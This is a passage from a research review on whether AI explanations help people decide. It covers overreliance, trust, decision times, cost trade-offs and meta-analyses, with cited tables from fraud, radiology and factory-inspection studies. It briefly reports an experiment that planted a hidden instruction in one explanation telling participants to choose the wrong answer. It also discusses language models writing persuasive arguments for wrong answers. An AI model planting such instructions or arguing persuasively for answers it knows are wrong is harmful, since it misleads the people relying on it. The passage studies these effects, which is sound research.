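By this reasoning, ordinary text from a language model should do little to prevent overreliance, because it is easy to read but often hard to check. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier experiments found that text supporting an AI's answer makes people rely on the AI too much, since they believe plausible arguments without examining them. Language models can also produce such arguments for either side. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers generated explanations by asking ChatGPT to say in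 under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive. Such text may be persuasive whether or not the answer it supports is correct.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how written explanations can appear to improve reliance without helping people spot errors. Adding them to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The margin of error for the 37.7% figure runs from about 32% to 44%, so explanations might have made people slightly better or noticeably worse at rejecting bad advice. The paper found no sign that explanations had a different effect when the AI was right than when it was wrong. People who follow all advice a little more often will do better overall if the AI is usually right.

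Links to evidence seem more promising because people can check the evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which clickable sources helped people accept a language model's correct answers and reject its incorrect ones. Highlighting inconsistencies in the answers made the sources more effective.

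Law and colleagues studied a chatbot that analyses visits to a shopping website. Participants rated ten of its claims, such as the share of visitors who put something in their basket. One group saw only the claims, another also saw the code behind them, and a third saw citations that explained each step of the calculation in plain terms. In the second of two experiments, four of the ten claims were wrong, and 90 people rated accuracy and reliability from −3 to +3.

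| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Accuracy of the incorrect claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| Reliability of the chatbot overall | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

People who saw citations were by far the best at telling correct claims from incorrect ones, but they gave the chatbot the lowest overall rating for reliability. Their rating was significantly lower than that of people who saw code. Someone choosing between citations and code by these ratings would choose code.

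However, the citations marked every incorrect claim in red, along with the part of the calculation that contradicted it. People may have just believed the red marking, and the experiment didn't include cases where it was wrong. The results for code are more informative, because nothing in the code pointed out the errors. Around half of that group were beginners at programming or had never programmed, but the group still rated the incorrect claims much lower than people with no explanation did. Law and colleagues also measured only how accurate the claims seemed, so it is unclear whether anyone would have made better decisions.

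### When is more trust a reasonable goal?

It is reasonable to want people to trust a good system. In the worked example, someone who accepted every recommendation would get 80 answers right, which is better than 78. Schemmer and colleagues note that people who cannot detect an AI's errors should always follow it when it is more accurate than they are on average. If these people keep rejecting the AI's advice, an explanation that persuades them to accept it is useful, even if they learn nothing about the model from it.

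People's feelings about a system also affect whether they keep using it. Schuff and colleagues compare this to research on teaching, in which students learned more from active classes than from lectures but felt they had learned less. That feeling could put students off the better method, and users might likewise give up on a good tool because its explanations take effort to understand.

But before trying to increase trust in a system, someone has to establish that it is good by testing its accuracy on similar cases. An explanation can't replace those tests because, as the bail experiment showed, it can make a bad model look good. Showing users the test results may be enough to persuade them, so a fair study would compare the explanation with a plain statement of the system's accuracy. It also matters who wants users to trust the system. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of financial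 advisers who earn a bonus when clients buy certain products, and who therefore want clients to accept their advice rather than become better at judging it.

*Adjust for Trust* proposes the narrower goal of showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. The hypothesis is that users will then reject good advice less often, without an equal increase in overreliance. This is more sensible than trying to raise trust all the time, but low trust isn't always a mistake. A user who has just seen the AI make an error may be right to be wary of its next answer.

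A better test of whether an explanation builds deserved trust is to try it on both good and bad systems. If it works, it should widen the gap in trust between them. Without explanations, people in Papenmeier and colleagues' study trusted the 97% accurate system 1.0 point more, on average, than the 3% accurate one. With faithful explanations, the gap was 0.8 points. People had already judged every tweet themselves, so they could see how good each system was without an explanation.

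## What does the time people take reveal?

Time is easier to measure than trust, and it matters to anyone who pays fraud analysts, but it is hard to interpret. Suppose analysts take 60 seconds per alert when they see only the model's score, and 45 seconds when they also see an explanation. The explanation may have led them straight to the important evidence, or it may have sounded so reasonable that they stopped looking. If they took 75 seconds, they might have been checking the explanation against the payment history, or just struggling to read a cluttered chart.

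### Quick acceptance and slow mistakes

People who accept an AI's answer without checking it finish sooner. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), people solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien. Those who followed more of the AI's wrong advice were also quicker on average. Time pressure also seems to make people rely on AI more. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

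In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. People took about half as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with them. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who saw it didn't comply. Some may have read the instruction and sensibly ignored it, but most probably skipped the explanation, since the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice.

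People took about four times as long to make their second decision when they read a text explanation as when they had no explanation, but the extra time didn't make them much better at telling whether the AI was right. When the AI disagreed with them, participants with no experience of AI who read these texts switched to its answer 77% of the time if it was right and 73% if it was wrong. Across all conditions, people were right in 75% of the second decisions they made within two seconds and 67% of those that took over 20 seconds. People presumably spend longer on harder cases, so this doesn't show that thinking longer causes mistakes.

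Even people with a good reason to be careful can take longer without making better decisions. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease in cartoon creatures, with AI advice but no explanations. Participants who believed that the disease was deadly and that mistakes could cost them a larger bonus took longer than the others, but followed more of the AI's wrong advice.

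### What the timer counts

Studies of decision time often measure different things. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) timed people from when they saw a question until they clicked "next", including any time spent opening sources. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) displayed each explanation word by word and started the timer only when the last word had appeared. With the delays they used, a 100-word explanation would take about six seconds to appear, and none of that would count. They found that extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down without significantly changing their accuracy. Since the timer left out most of the reading, the full slowdown was larger, and even the milder explanations probably took people longer than a prediction alone.

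The recorded time can also include time not spent thinking. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people gave a probability, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer with a slider. Those who took longer after the advice changed their answers more, but this may be partly because moving the slider takes time.

### Averages, interruptions and practice

Decision times can't fall below zero, but they can be very long, so a few slow decisions can distort the average. In an invented example, an analyst reviews five alerts without explanations in 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30 seconds, and five with explanations in 14, 16, 18, 20 and 182 seconds, with a phone call delaying the last one. The average doubles from 25 seconds to 50, while the median, the middle value, falls from 25 to 18. In Spillner and colleagues' data, the average was also well above the median, at 13.2 seconds compared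 with 5.9.

Researchers often analyse the logarithm of each time instead, which reduces the influence of very long ones. A difference in average log time then becomes a ratio:

ratio of typical times = e^b

Here b is the difference between the two averages of the natural logarithm of time. Spillner and colleagues estimated b at 1.381 for text explanations. Because e^1.381 is about 4.0, this corresponds to "four times as long".

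An employer pays for total time, which medians and average log times can misrepresent. Suppose an explanation changes the time for an easy case from 10 seconds to 15, and for a hard case from 100 seconds to 70. The average log time rises slightly, which suggests that the explanation slows people down, but the total falls from 110 seconds to 85. A study that claims an explanation saves labour should therefore also report the total or mean time.

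Researchers also need a rule for handling interruptions, preferably chosen before they see the results. Marusich and colleagues removed any decision that took more than three standard deviations longer than that person's average, which excluded 2.3% of decisions. This rule would remove a decision interrupted by one long phone call. But each person made only 20 decisions, so two equally long calls would increase the standard deviation enough to keep both interrupted decisions in the data.

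Practice also affects times, because people speed up as they learn a task. Johnson's participants diagnosed the creatures faster with AI advice than without it, but they always worked without it first and saw the same images both times, so practice could explain some or all of the difference. Researchers can give each condition to different people or randomise the order, though randomising doesn't always solve the problem. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked against a timer kept behaving much the same way after it was gone.

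Researchers should analyse times separately for right and wrong advice. In Johnson's low-stakes group, people who took longer over a case were more likely to keep their own answer, which helped when the AI was wrong and hurt when it was right. Under high stakes, the benefit disappeared. Multiplying the two reported odds ratios, 3.09 × 0.32, gives about 1, which means that time had no relationship with deferring to wrong advice in this group, although Johnson says that people deferred more as they took longer.

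### Which explanations take longest to use?

Time is easier to interpret when people can't answer without using the explanation. For *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online to answer questions about the medicines or meals that a model would recommend to aliens. Each question came with the model's supposed rules, which the researchers had written by hand. People had no prior knowledge of what aliens need, so they had to work through the rules. They predicted a recommendation, checked whether a given one was right, or decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right.

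The researchers timed people from when the question appeared until they submitted an answer, and analysed only the times for correct answers. They subtracted each person's average so that slow readers wouldn't distort the comparison, and excluded six people who took more than five minutes over a question. The table gives the estimated extra seconds for each change to the rules.

| Change to the rules | Medicines | Meals |
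|---|---|---|
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more item in each rule's recommendation | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A concept here is a combination of facts that the rules use repeatedly. In fraud detection, it might be "a new device and a foreign address". The rules can define this once as a "risky login" and reuse the name, or repeat the full combination every time. Lage and colleagues expected names to save time, but people were slower with them, perhaps because they had to look up the definitions.

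Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two rules to ten added about 9. Adding new concepts and naming them each had a statistically significant effect for both medicines and meals. Longer rules and more rules each had a significant effect for only one of the two, and repetition had no significant effect for either. Someone designing an explanation for fraud analysts should therefore worry more about unfamiliar concepts than about a few extra lines.

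None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told people to put accuracy first and speed second, so people took longer over harder rules. Under a deadline, the same rules might have caused more mistakes. Their results also come from people who are fairly good at logic, since more than half of those recruited failed the practice questions and were left out. Unlike these participants, a fraud analyst can ignore a difficult explanation, in which case a more complicated one might not take any longer.

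### Putting a price on time and errors

An explanation that saves time may also cause mistakes. To compare the two, someone has to put a price on both:

net saving = (time saved × value of time) − (added errors × cost of an error)

If an explanation saves an analyst 10 seconds on each of 1,000 cases, it frees about 2.8 hours, worth about $100 at $36 an hour. If the average mistake costs $50, two added mistakes cancel that saving. By the same calculation, an explanation that adds 10 seconds per case is worthwhile if it prevents more than two mistakes per 1,000 cases.

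Two more mistakes in 1,000 cases lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, a drop far too small for a typical user study to detect. Weerts and colleagues' experiment with students could rule out only a change of more than five points. A five-point drop would add 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases and cost $2,500. If analysts are right about 80% of the time, ruling out a drop of 0.2 points would take over 200,000 decisions in each group. An explanation can therefore easily lose money even when a study finds that it makes people faster with no significant loss of accuracy.

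The prices are uncertain. Saving ten seconds on some cases may be worth nothing if analysts can't use the time to review more of them, whereas an emergency doctor's time may be worth far more than their salary. Blocking an honest customer costs a different amount from letting a thief through, so a careful calculation would count these errors separately.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) give a real example of the exchange in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked people to judge whether claims were true, with the help of either ten Wikipedia passages or a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had based on the same passages. Each group had 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims.

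| | Wikipedia passages | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per claim | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Correct overall | 73% | 74% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was right | 79% | 87% |
| Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | 54% | 35% |

The explanation saved people a minute and a half per claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed the errors. Overall accuracy held up only because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. If the rates in the last two rows stayed the same, people would be more accurate with the passages whenever ChatGPT was right less than about 70% of the time. No group saw the verdict without its explanation, so some of the time saved may have come from the verdict alone.

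### Cutting fraud reviews from 15 minutes to 3

One of the largest reported time savings comes from the Chinese online retailer JD.com. *SHERLOCK* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to investigate suspicious cases. The system looks up the company's own terms, similar past cases and innocent reasons for odd behavior. For example, many orders may come from one internet address because they were all placed on the same campus. The system then checks its first analysis against the evidence and gives the analyst a verdict with reasons.

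In a live test, the company randomly sent 80% of requests to Sherlock and 20% to the older system.

| | Older system | Sherlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 15.24 minutes | 3.13 minutes |
| Time within which 95% of reviews finished | 45.10 minutes | 8.50 minutes |
| Analyses that experts accepted | 31% | 82% |
| Cases reviewed per day | 945 | 4,600 |

The random assignment and the size of the difference make this good evidence that Sherlock as a whole saved time, but poor evidence about the effect of explanations, because the older system also gave them, as standard sentences about the features that mattered most to its models. Sherlock changed the text, the models, the verdicts, the background knowledge and how much of the investigation analysts had to do themselves. Lu and colleagues attribute the saving mainly to Sherlock's ability to turn many kinds of data into readable reasoning,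 which is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. They could do so by hiding the reasoning from a random half of the analysts and keeping everything else about Sherlock the same.

The company reviewed more cases a day because each one took less time, so the increase isn't separate evidence either. Reviewing 945 cases at 15.24 minutes each takes 240 hours, the same as reviewing 4,600 cases at 3.13 minutes each.

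Lu and colleagues don't report whether the analysts' final decisions were as accurate as before. The higher acceptance rate may mean that Sherlock's analyses were better, but acceptance would also be high and reviews short if analysts approved the analyses without much checking. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, the better version of Sherlock caught 84% of malicious cases, compared with 82% for the older system, but it wrongly flagged 10% of innocent cases instead of 4%. If analysts saved time by not correcting those extra false alarms, a larger share of honest customers stayed wrongly flagged.

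### When a time saving is enough

Shorter times alone can support the claim that the same staff can handle more cases, as long as the quality of their decisions hasn't fallen by enough to matter. The consequences of a mistake determine how large a fall matters, so researchers should use them to set the margin for a non-inferiority test before the study begins. They should also count the work that mistakes create later, such as handling complaints from customers whose payments the company wrongly blocked.

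A time saving can't show that people understood the model, checked its advice or made better decisions. JD.com could support the claim about throughput by having senior experts rejudge a random sample of cases from both systems, without telling them which system the first analyst had used.

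## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Most organisations value high fidelity, trust and speed mainly because they hope these will lead to better decisions. Researchers can measure people's decisions directly by counting how many are correct.

### Four scores

A study should measure four scores: those of people alone, the model alone, people shown the model's predictions, and people shown both predictions and explanations. In this invented example, fraud analysts and a model judge the same 100 alerts.

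| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 62 |
| Model alone | 80 |
| Analyst with the model's prediction | 78 |
| Analyst with the prediction and an explanation | 79 |

A company that sells explanations could truthfully advertise that they came with a rise from 62 correct decisions to 79. But analysts got 78 right with the prediction alone, so the explanation added only one of the 17 extra correct decisions:

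effect of the explanation = score with prediction and explanation − score with prediction only

The model's own score shows whether the analyst is adding anything:

complementary gain = score of the person and model together − the higher of their separate scores

Here the gain is 79 − 80 = −1. Complementary performance requires a positive gain, so a company that cared only about accuracy would let the model decide alone. If the law requires a person to make the decision, the useful comparison is between 78 and 79.

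An explanation can help a lot, for example by raising analysts' scores from 65 to 79, without producing complementary performance. People and a model can also achieve complementary performance when no explanation is given.

### A missing group of anaesthesiologists

Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017) measured only three of the four scores in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*. They built Prescience, a system that estimates the risk that a patient's blood oxygen will fall too low and lists the factors behind the estimate. In one example, the odds are about 2.4 times the normal level, which is the product of four factors: 1.9 for a high body mass index, 1.4 for shallow breaths, 0.75 for a normal pulse and 1.2 for everything else.

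Five anaesthesiologists studied recorded data from past operations and estimated the risk of low oxygen, with help from Prescience on about half of the cases. Each score below is the chance that someone rates a random case that led to low oxygen as riskier than a random case that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect predictions 1.

| | Doctors alone | Prescience alone | Doctors with estimate and explanation |
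|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |

Prescience clearly helped, and memory can't explain the improvement because no doctor judged the same case twice. But no doctor saw the risk estimate without its explanation. With the estimate alone, doctors might have scored 0.70 during surgery, or 0.80, so the explanation could have raised their scores a lot or lowered them. Lundberg and colleagues calculate that Prescience could let American doctors anticipate 2.4 million more episodes of low oxygen a year. Even if that is right, the figure is for the whole system, not its explanations alone.

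The explanations may also help doctors reduce the risk, which the experiment didn't test because participants only had to estimate it. A doctor who learns that shallow breaths are raising the risk can adjust the ventilator, and about 20% of Prescience's estimate depends on drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared people who had no AI, people who saw only its predictions (the group the anaesthesia study lacked), and people who saw its predictions with explanations. Predictions tended to improve accuracy, but there was no conclusive evidence that explanations had a meaningful effect. People had some ability to tell when the AI was wrong, and explanations didn't significantly change that ability.

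The model-alone score is just as easy to overlook. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had apparently helped, and found that the AI alone would have done better than the people using it. In one study, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In the apartment-pricing experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the average error was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

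When a model is much more accurate than the people using it, an explanation can raise their accuracy just by making them agree with the model more often.

### What happens on average?

Single experiments can mislead, so researchers also combine many of them in a meta-analysis. To put different tasks on a common scale, they often use the standardised mean difference:

standardised difference = (average score with explanations − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of people's scores

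If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is a gain of five points.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the most relevant meta-analysis, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. People given an AI's predictions and explanations performed better than people with no support, by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76; 4,589 participants). Compared with people given the AI's output without an explanation, the gain was only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). If task scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, these are gains of about five points and one point. The two estimates come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other wouldn't reliably measure the effect of predictions alone.

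Even the small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result. Common problems included unclear randomisation and excluding participants after assigning them to groups.

| Risk of bias | Explanations against no support | Explanations against AI output only |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Some concerns | 0.37 | 0.11 |
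| High | No studies | 0.28 |

In the comparison that isolates explanations, studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits. The 0.28 estimate is uncertain because only four studies in the whole analysis had a high risk. Without them, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the average benefit could be zero and is unlikely to be large. In the comparison with no support, the studies with the lowest risk reported the largest gains, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

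The average effect is small, but a few experiments found quite different effects. Haag estimates that half of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance, and five unusual results account for most of those differences. Without them, the average is still 0.10 but the share of variation due to real differences falls to 15%, so most of the remaining results are compatible with much the same small benefit.

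The type of explanation doesn't seem to account for these exceptions. The average gain over the AI's output alone was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation has no systematic effect is a little too strong, because the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be noticeably worse or better than the others.

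An earlier meta-analysis from 2022, also led by Schemmer, reached a similar result with less evidence. According to Haag, it found that explanations had a small but not statistically significant benefit over AI support alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI-assisted decisions, counts 44 studies from nine papers in the meta-analysis, and reports that explanations helped more with text than with tables. With so few papers, a couple of successful experiments with text could produce that difference.

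In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) studied complementary performance using 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on the standardised scale, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either result.

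This is weaker evidence about explanations than Haag's, because it compares experiments that used explanations with others that didn't, and those experiments may also have differed in their tasks, models and participants. Haag compared groups within the same studies, so most of these factors stayed the same.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by an average of 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments with the same design but different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. This is plausibly because people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

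### Convincing people of right and wrong answers

Bansal and colleagues selected test questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average person, so that people couldn't do well just by agreeing with it. Participants recruited online judged 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from an American law school entrance test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

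Each condition had around 100 people. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, either LIME highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, or a researcher picked out a convincing phrase. For the logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument. Everyone learned the right answer after each question. For the reviews, people could earn accuracy bonuses only by doing better than the AI.

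On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME's highlighting was added. People and the AI therefore achieved complementary performance even without explanations. From the reported averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of the highlighting runs from a loss of about 2.4 percentage points to a gain of about 0.6, so the experiment rules out a gain of even one point. In the other two tasks, every group that had the AI also achieved complementary performance, and no explanation produced a significant improvement.

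On the beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, as in the earlier worked example on reliance. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on those reviews easy to see, and so learned to be sceptical of it.

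The experiment gives little support for the idea that better explanations would have produced better results. Phrases chosen by a researcher didn't significantly improve on the AI's own highlighting, although more people said they were useful. For the logic questions, the researchers shortened a textbook's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong ones in the same style. This in effect made wrong answers sound as reasonable as right ones, which is a harsh but fair test for an AI that can produce an argument for any answer.

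Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People then agreed with the AI's low-confidence answers less often. But after rejecting a wrong answer to a logic question, they still had to find the right one, and they weren't significantly more accurate.

### Heat maps for circuit boards and chest X-rays

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found much larger benefits in two randomised experiments. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked at 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. About half also saw a heat map that highlighted where the board looked different from faultless ones.

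In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one lesion. They all saw a similar score, and about half also saw a heat map of the areas that had most influenced it.

Because most of the pictures showed nothing wrong, someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two kinds of picture:

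balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of normal cases judged correctly + share of defective cases judged correctly)

Approving everything scores only 50%. The factory's AI judged 169 of 172 good boards and 26 of 28 defective ones correctly, which gives 95.6%.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
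| Correct AI judgements followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Correct AI judgements followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | |

The first two columns give a fair estimate of what the heat maps added, because both groups saw the same scores. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for factory workers (95% confidence interval about 3 to 12) and 4.7 points for radiologists (about 1 to 8). Neither the workers nor the radiologists took significantly longer with heat maps. The main analysis excluded five workers in the score-only group and one in the heat-map group who ran out of time. This could have biased the comparison, but including everyone gave a similar result.

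The evidence about catching the AI's mistakes is much weaker, because the AI made only five errors in each set of pictures. The rise from 86.4% to 96.9% means each factory worker caught about half an error more on average, and the fall from 57.7% to 50.8% means each radiologist caught about a third of an error fewer. The radiologists showed no sign of getting better at rejecting the AI's mistakes, although Senoner and colleagues argue that experts can use explanations to check the AI against their own knowledge.

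The heat maps didn't help radiologists find more lesions either. Radiologists wrongly reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays without heat maps and 23% with them (calculated from the balanced accuracy and the share of lesions found). The whole improvement came from about four fewer false alarms per radiologist. That is still valuable, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary scan.

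People with heat maps scored slightly higher on average than the AI in both experiments. But neither experiment had a group of experts working without AI, so we can't tell whether the experts and the AI achieved complementary performance, and the radiologists might have done better alone.

### Which differences could explain the results?

The two sets of experiments differed in almost every way, including the people, the tasks, the models and the explanations.

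| | Beer reviews | Circuit boards | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Online workers | Factory workers | Radiologists |
| AI alone | 84% | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Gain from explanations | About −1 point | 7.7 points | 4.7 points |
| What the explanation highlighted | Influential words | Areas unlike a faultless board | Influential areas |
| How to check the AI's answer | Read the whole review | Compare the area with a faultless board | Judge whether the area shows a lesion |

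The results for reviews use ordinary accuracy, and the others use balanced accuracy.

Expertise is the most obvious explanation, because factory workers know what a faulty component looks like, and people who don't might not be able to use the heat map. Senoner and colleagues tested this by repeating the factory task with online workers, this time measuring all four scores. People scored 72.4% alone, 81.4% with the AI's score and 87.6% with the heat map as well, while the AI alone scored 95.6%. The heat map added 6.3 points (calculated before rounding), nearly as much as for the factory workers. With samples of this size, expertise could still make a moderate difference, but people didn't need it to benefit from these heat maps.

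This version of the experiment also shows that an explanation can help without producing complementary performance. The heat map accounted for about 40% of the improvement over working alone, far more than in the invented fraud example, but people with heat maps still did worse than if they had accepted every recommendation.

Another possible explanation is that the heat maps mainly persuaded people to accept a very good AI. The AI was right about 195 of the 200 boards, but the researchers didn't tell the factory workers how accurate it was. Heat maps led the average worker to accept about ten more of its correct judgements, but to catch only half an error more. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the AI was wrong much more often, so persuasion did more harm. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, which gave them another way to learn how far to trust the AI.

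This account probably explains part of the factory result, but not all of it. The online workers also overruled more of the AI's mistakes when they had heat maps (79.1%) than when they didn't (65.8%). Each of them saw only five mistakes, but the comparison involved 288 people and the difference was statistically significant. If heat maps had only made people more willing to agree with the AI, this percentage should have fallen. Senoner and colleagues could have measured the effect of persuasion by telling another group that the AI is right about 97.5% of boards and showing them no heat maps, but they didn't include such a group.

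The remaining explanation is that heat maps made the AI's answers easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023), who had both worked on the experiments with reviews and logic questions, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Their main example is a maze. Deciding whether a maze has a way out can take a long time, but if the AI highlights a route, anyone can quickly check whether the route crosses a wall.

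A highlighted circuit board is similar, because the worker only has to compare one area with the picture of a faultless board. If the component is missing, the board is defective, whatever led the AI to flag it. A highlighted word in a beer review is much less helpful, since a reviewer who calls the smell "wonderful" may go on to say the beer tastes awful. Chest X-rays seem to fall in between. The heat map shows radiologists where to look, but they have no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

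Fok lists 29 results from earlier studies, all of which fit the theory. All five in which the explanation allowed verification showed complementary performance. Of the other 24 results, 21 didn't show it, and the remaining three showed it even without explanations. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who proposed the theory also decided which explanations allowed verification, apparently knowing the results. Independent judges who hadn't seen the results might have classified some explanations differently.

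Better evidence comes from experiments that vary how hard an explanation is to check while keeping the task similar. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which supplied the maze task, found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking worthwhile. This supports the idea that ease of checking matters, but doesn't show that it caused the difference between circuit boards and beer reviews.

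Fok also claims that fidelity is largely irrelevant to how well people decide. This is plausible for mazes, where a valid route proves a way out exists even if the AI found its answer by some other method. It would be less true of a heat map that people use to decide where to look. If the AI had detected a missing component but the map highlighted a different one, a worker could check the highlighted area, find nothing wrong and approve a defective board.

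People can also confirm the reason an explanation gives without being able to tell whether the AI's answer is right. A fraud analyst who has confirmed that a customer tried four cards still doesn't know whether the payment is genuine, because honest customers sometimes do that too. If the theory is right, such an explanation should improve decisions much less than a heat map of a circuit board does. A direct test would be to repeat the factory experiment and hide the picture of the faultless board from half of the participants in each group. The heat maps should then help those participants less, even though the AI, its scores and its explanations would be the same.

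## How did two studies of the same fraud task reach different verdicts?

Two experiments on the same fraud task reached conflicting conclusions, although their data conflict much less. Both used past payments from the same large online retailer, the same fraud model, the same three professional analysts and the same three explanation methods. The first paper suggests that explanations make analysts more accurate than the model's score alone does, while the second concludes that explanations only slow analysts down.

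### The first experiment

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked the analysts to accept or reject payments from the review band, where the model is least certain. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each payment. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees.

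All three methods listed the six most influential features in plain words, with red for features that raised the risk and green for those that lowered it. Because the layout was the same, any differences between the methods had to come from their content. The researchers selected the payments so that about half were fraudulent.

| What analysts saw | Payments | Correct | Frauds caught | Good payments blocked | Average time | Agreement |
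|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s | 0.41 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s | −0.02 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s | 0.53 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s | 0.30 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s | 0.15 |

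The last column is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when analysts always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. It comes from a small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed.

Jesus and colleagues counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. At the 0.1 threshold, showing analysts the score made them significantly faster but significantly less accurate, with a p-value of 0.08 for accuracy.

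The abstract states that all three explanation methods improved accuracy compared with the score alone. The results section adds that none of these improvements was statistically significant. SHAP had the largest lead, 8.7 percentage points, and a rough margin of error shows why even that is inconclusive:

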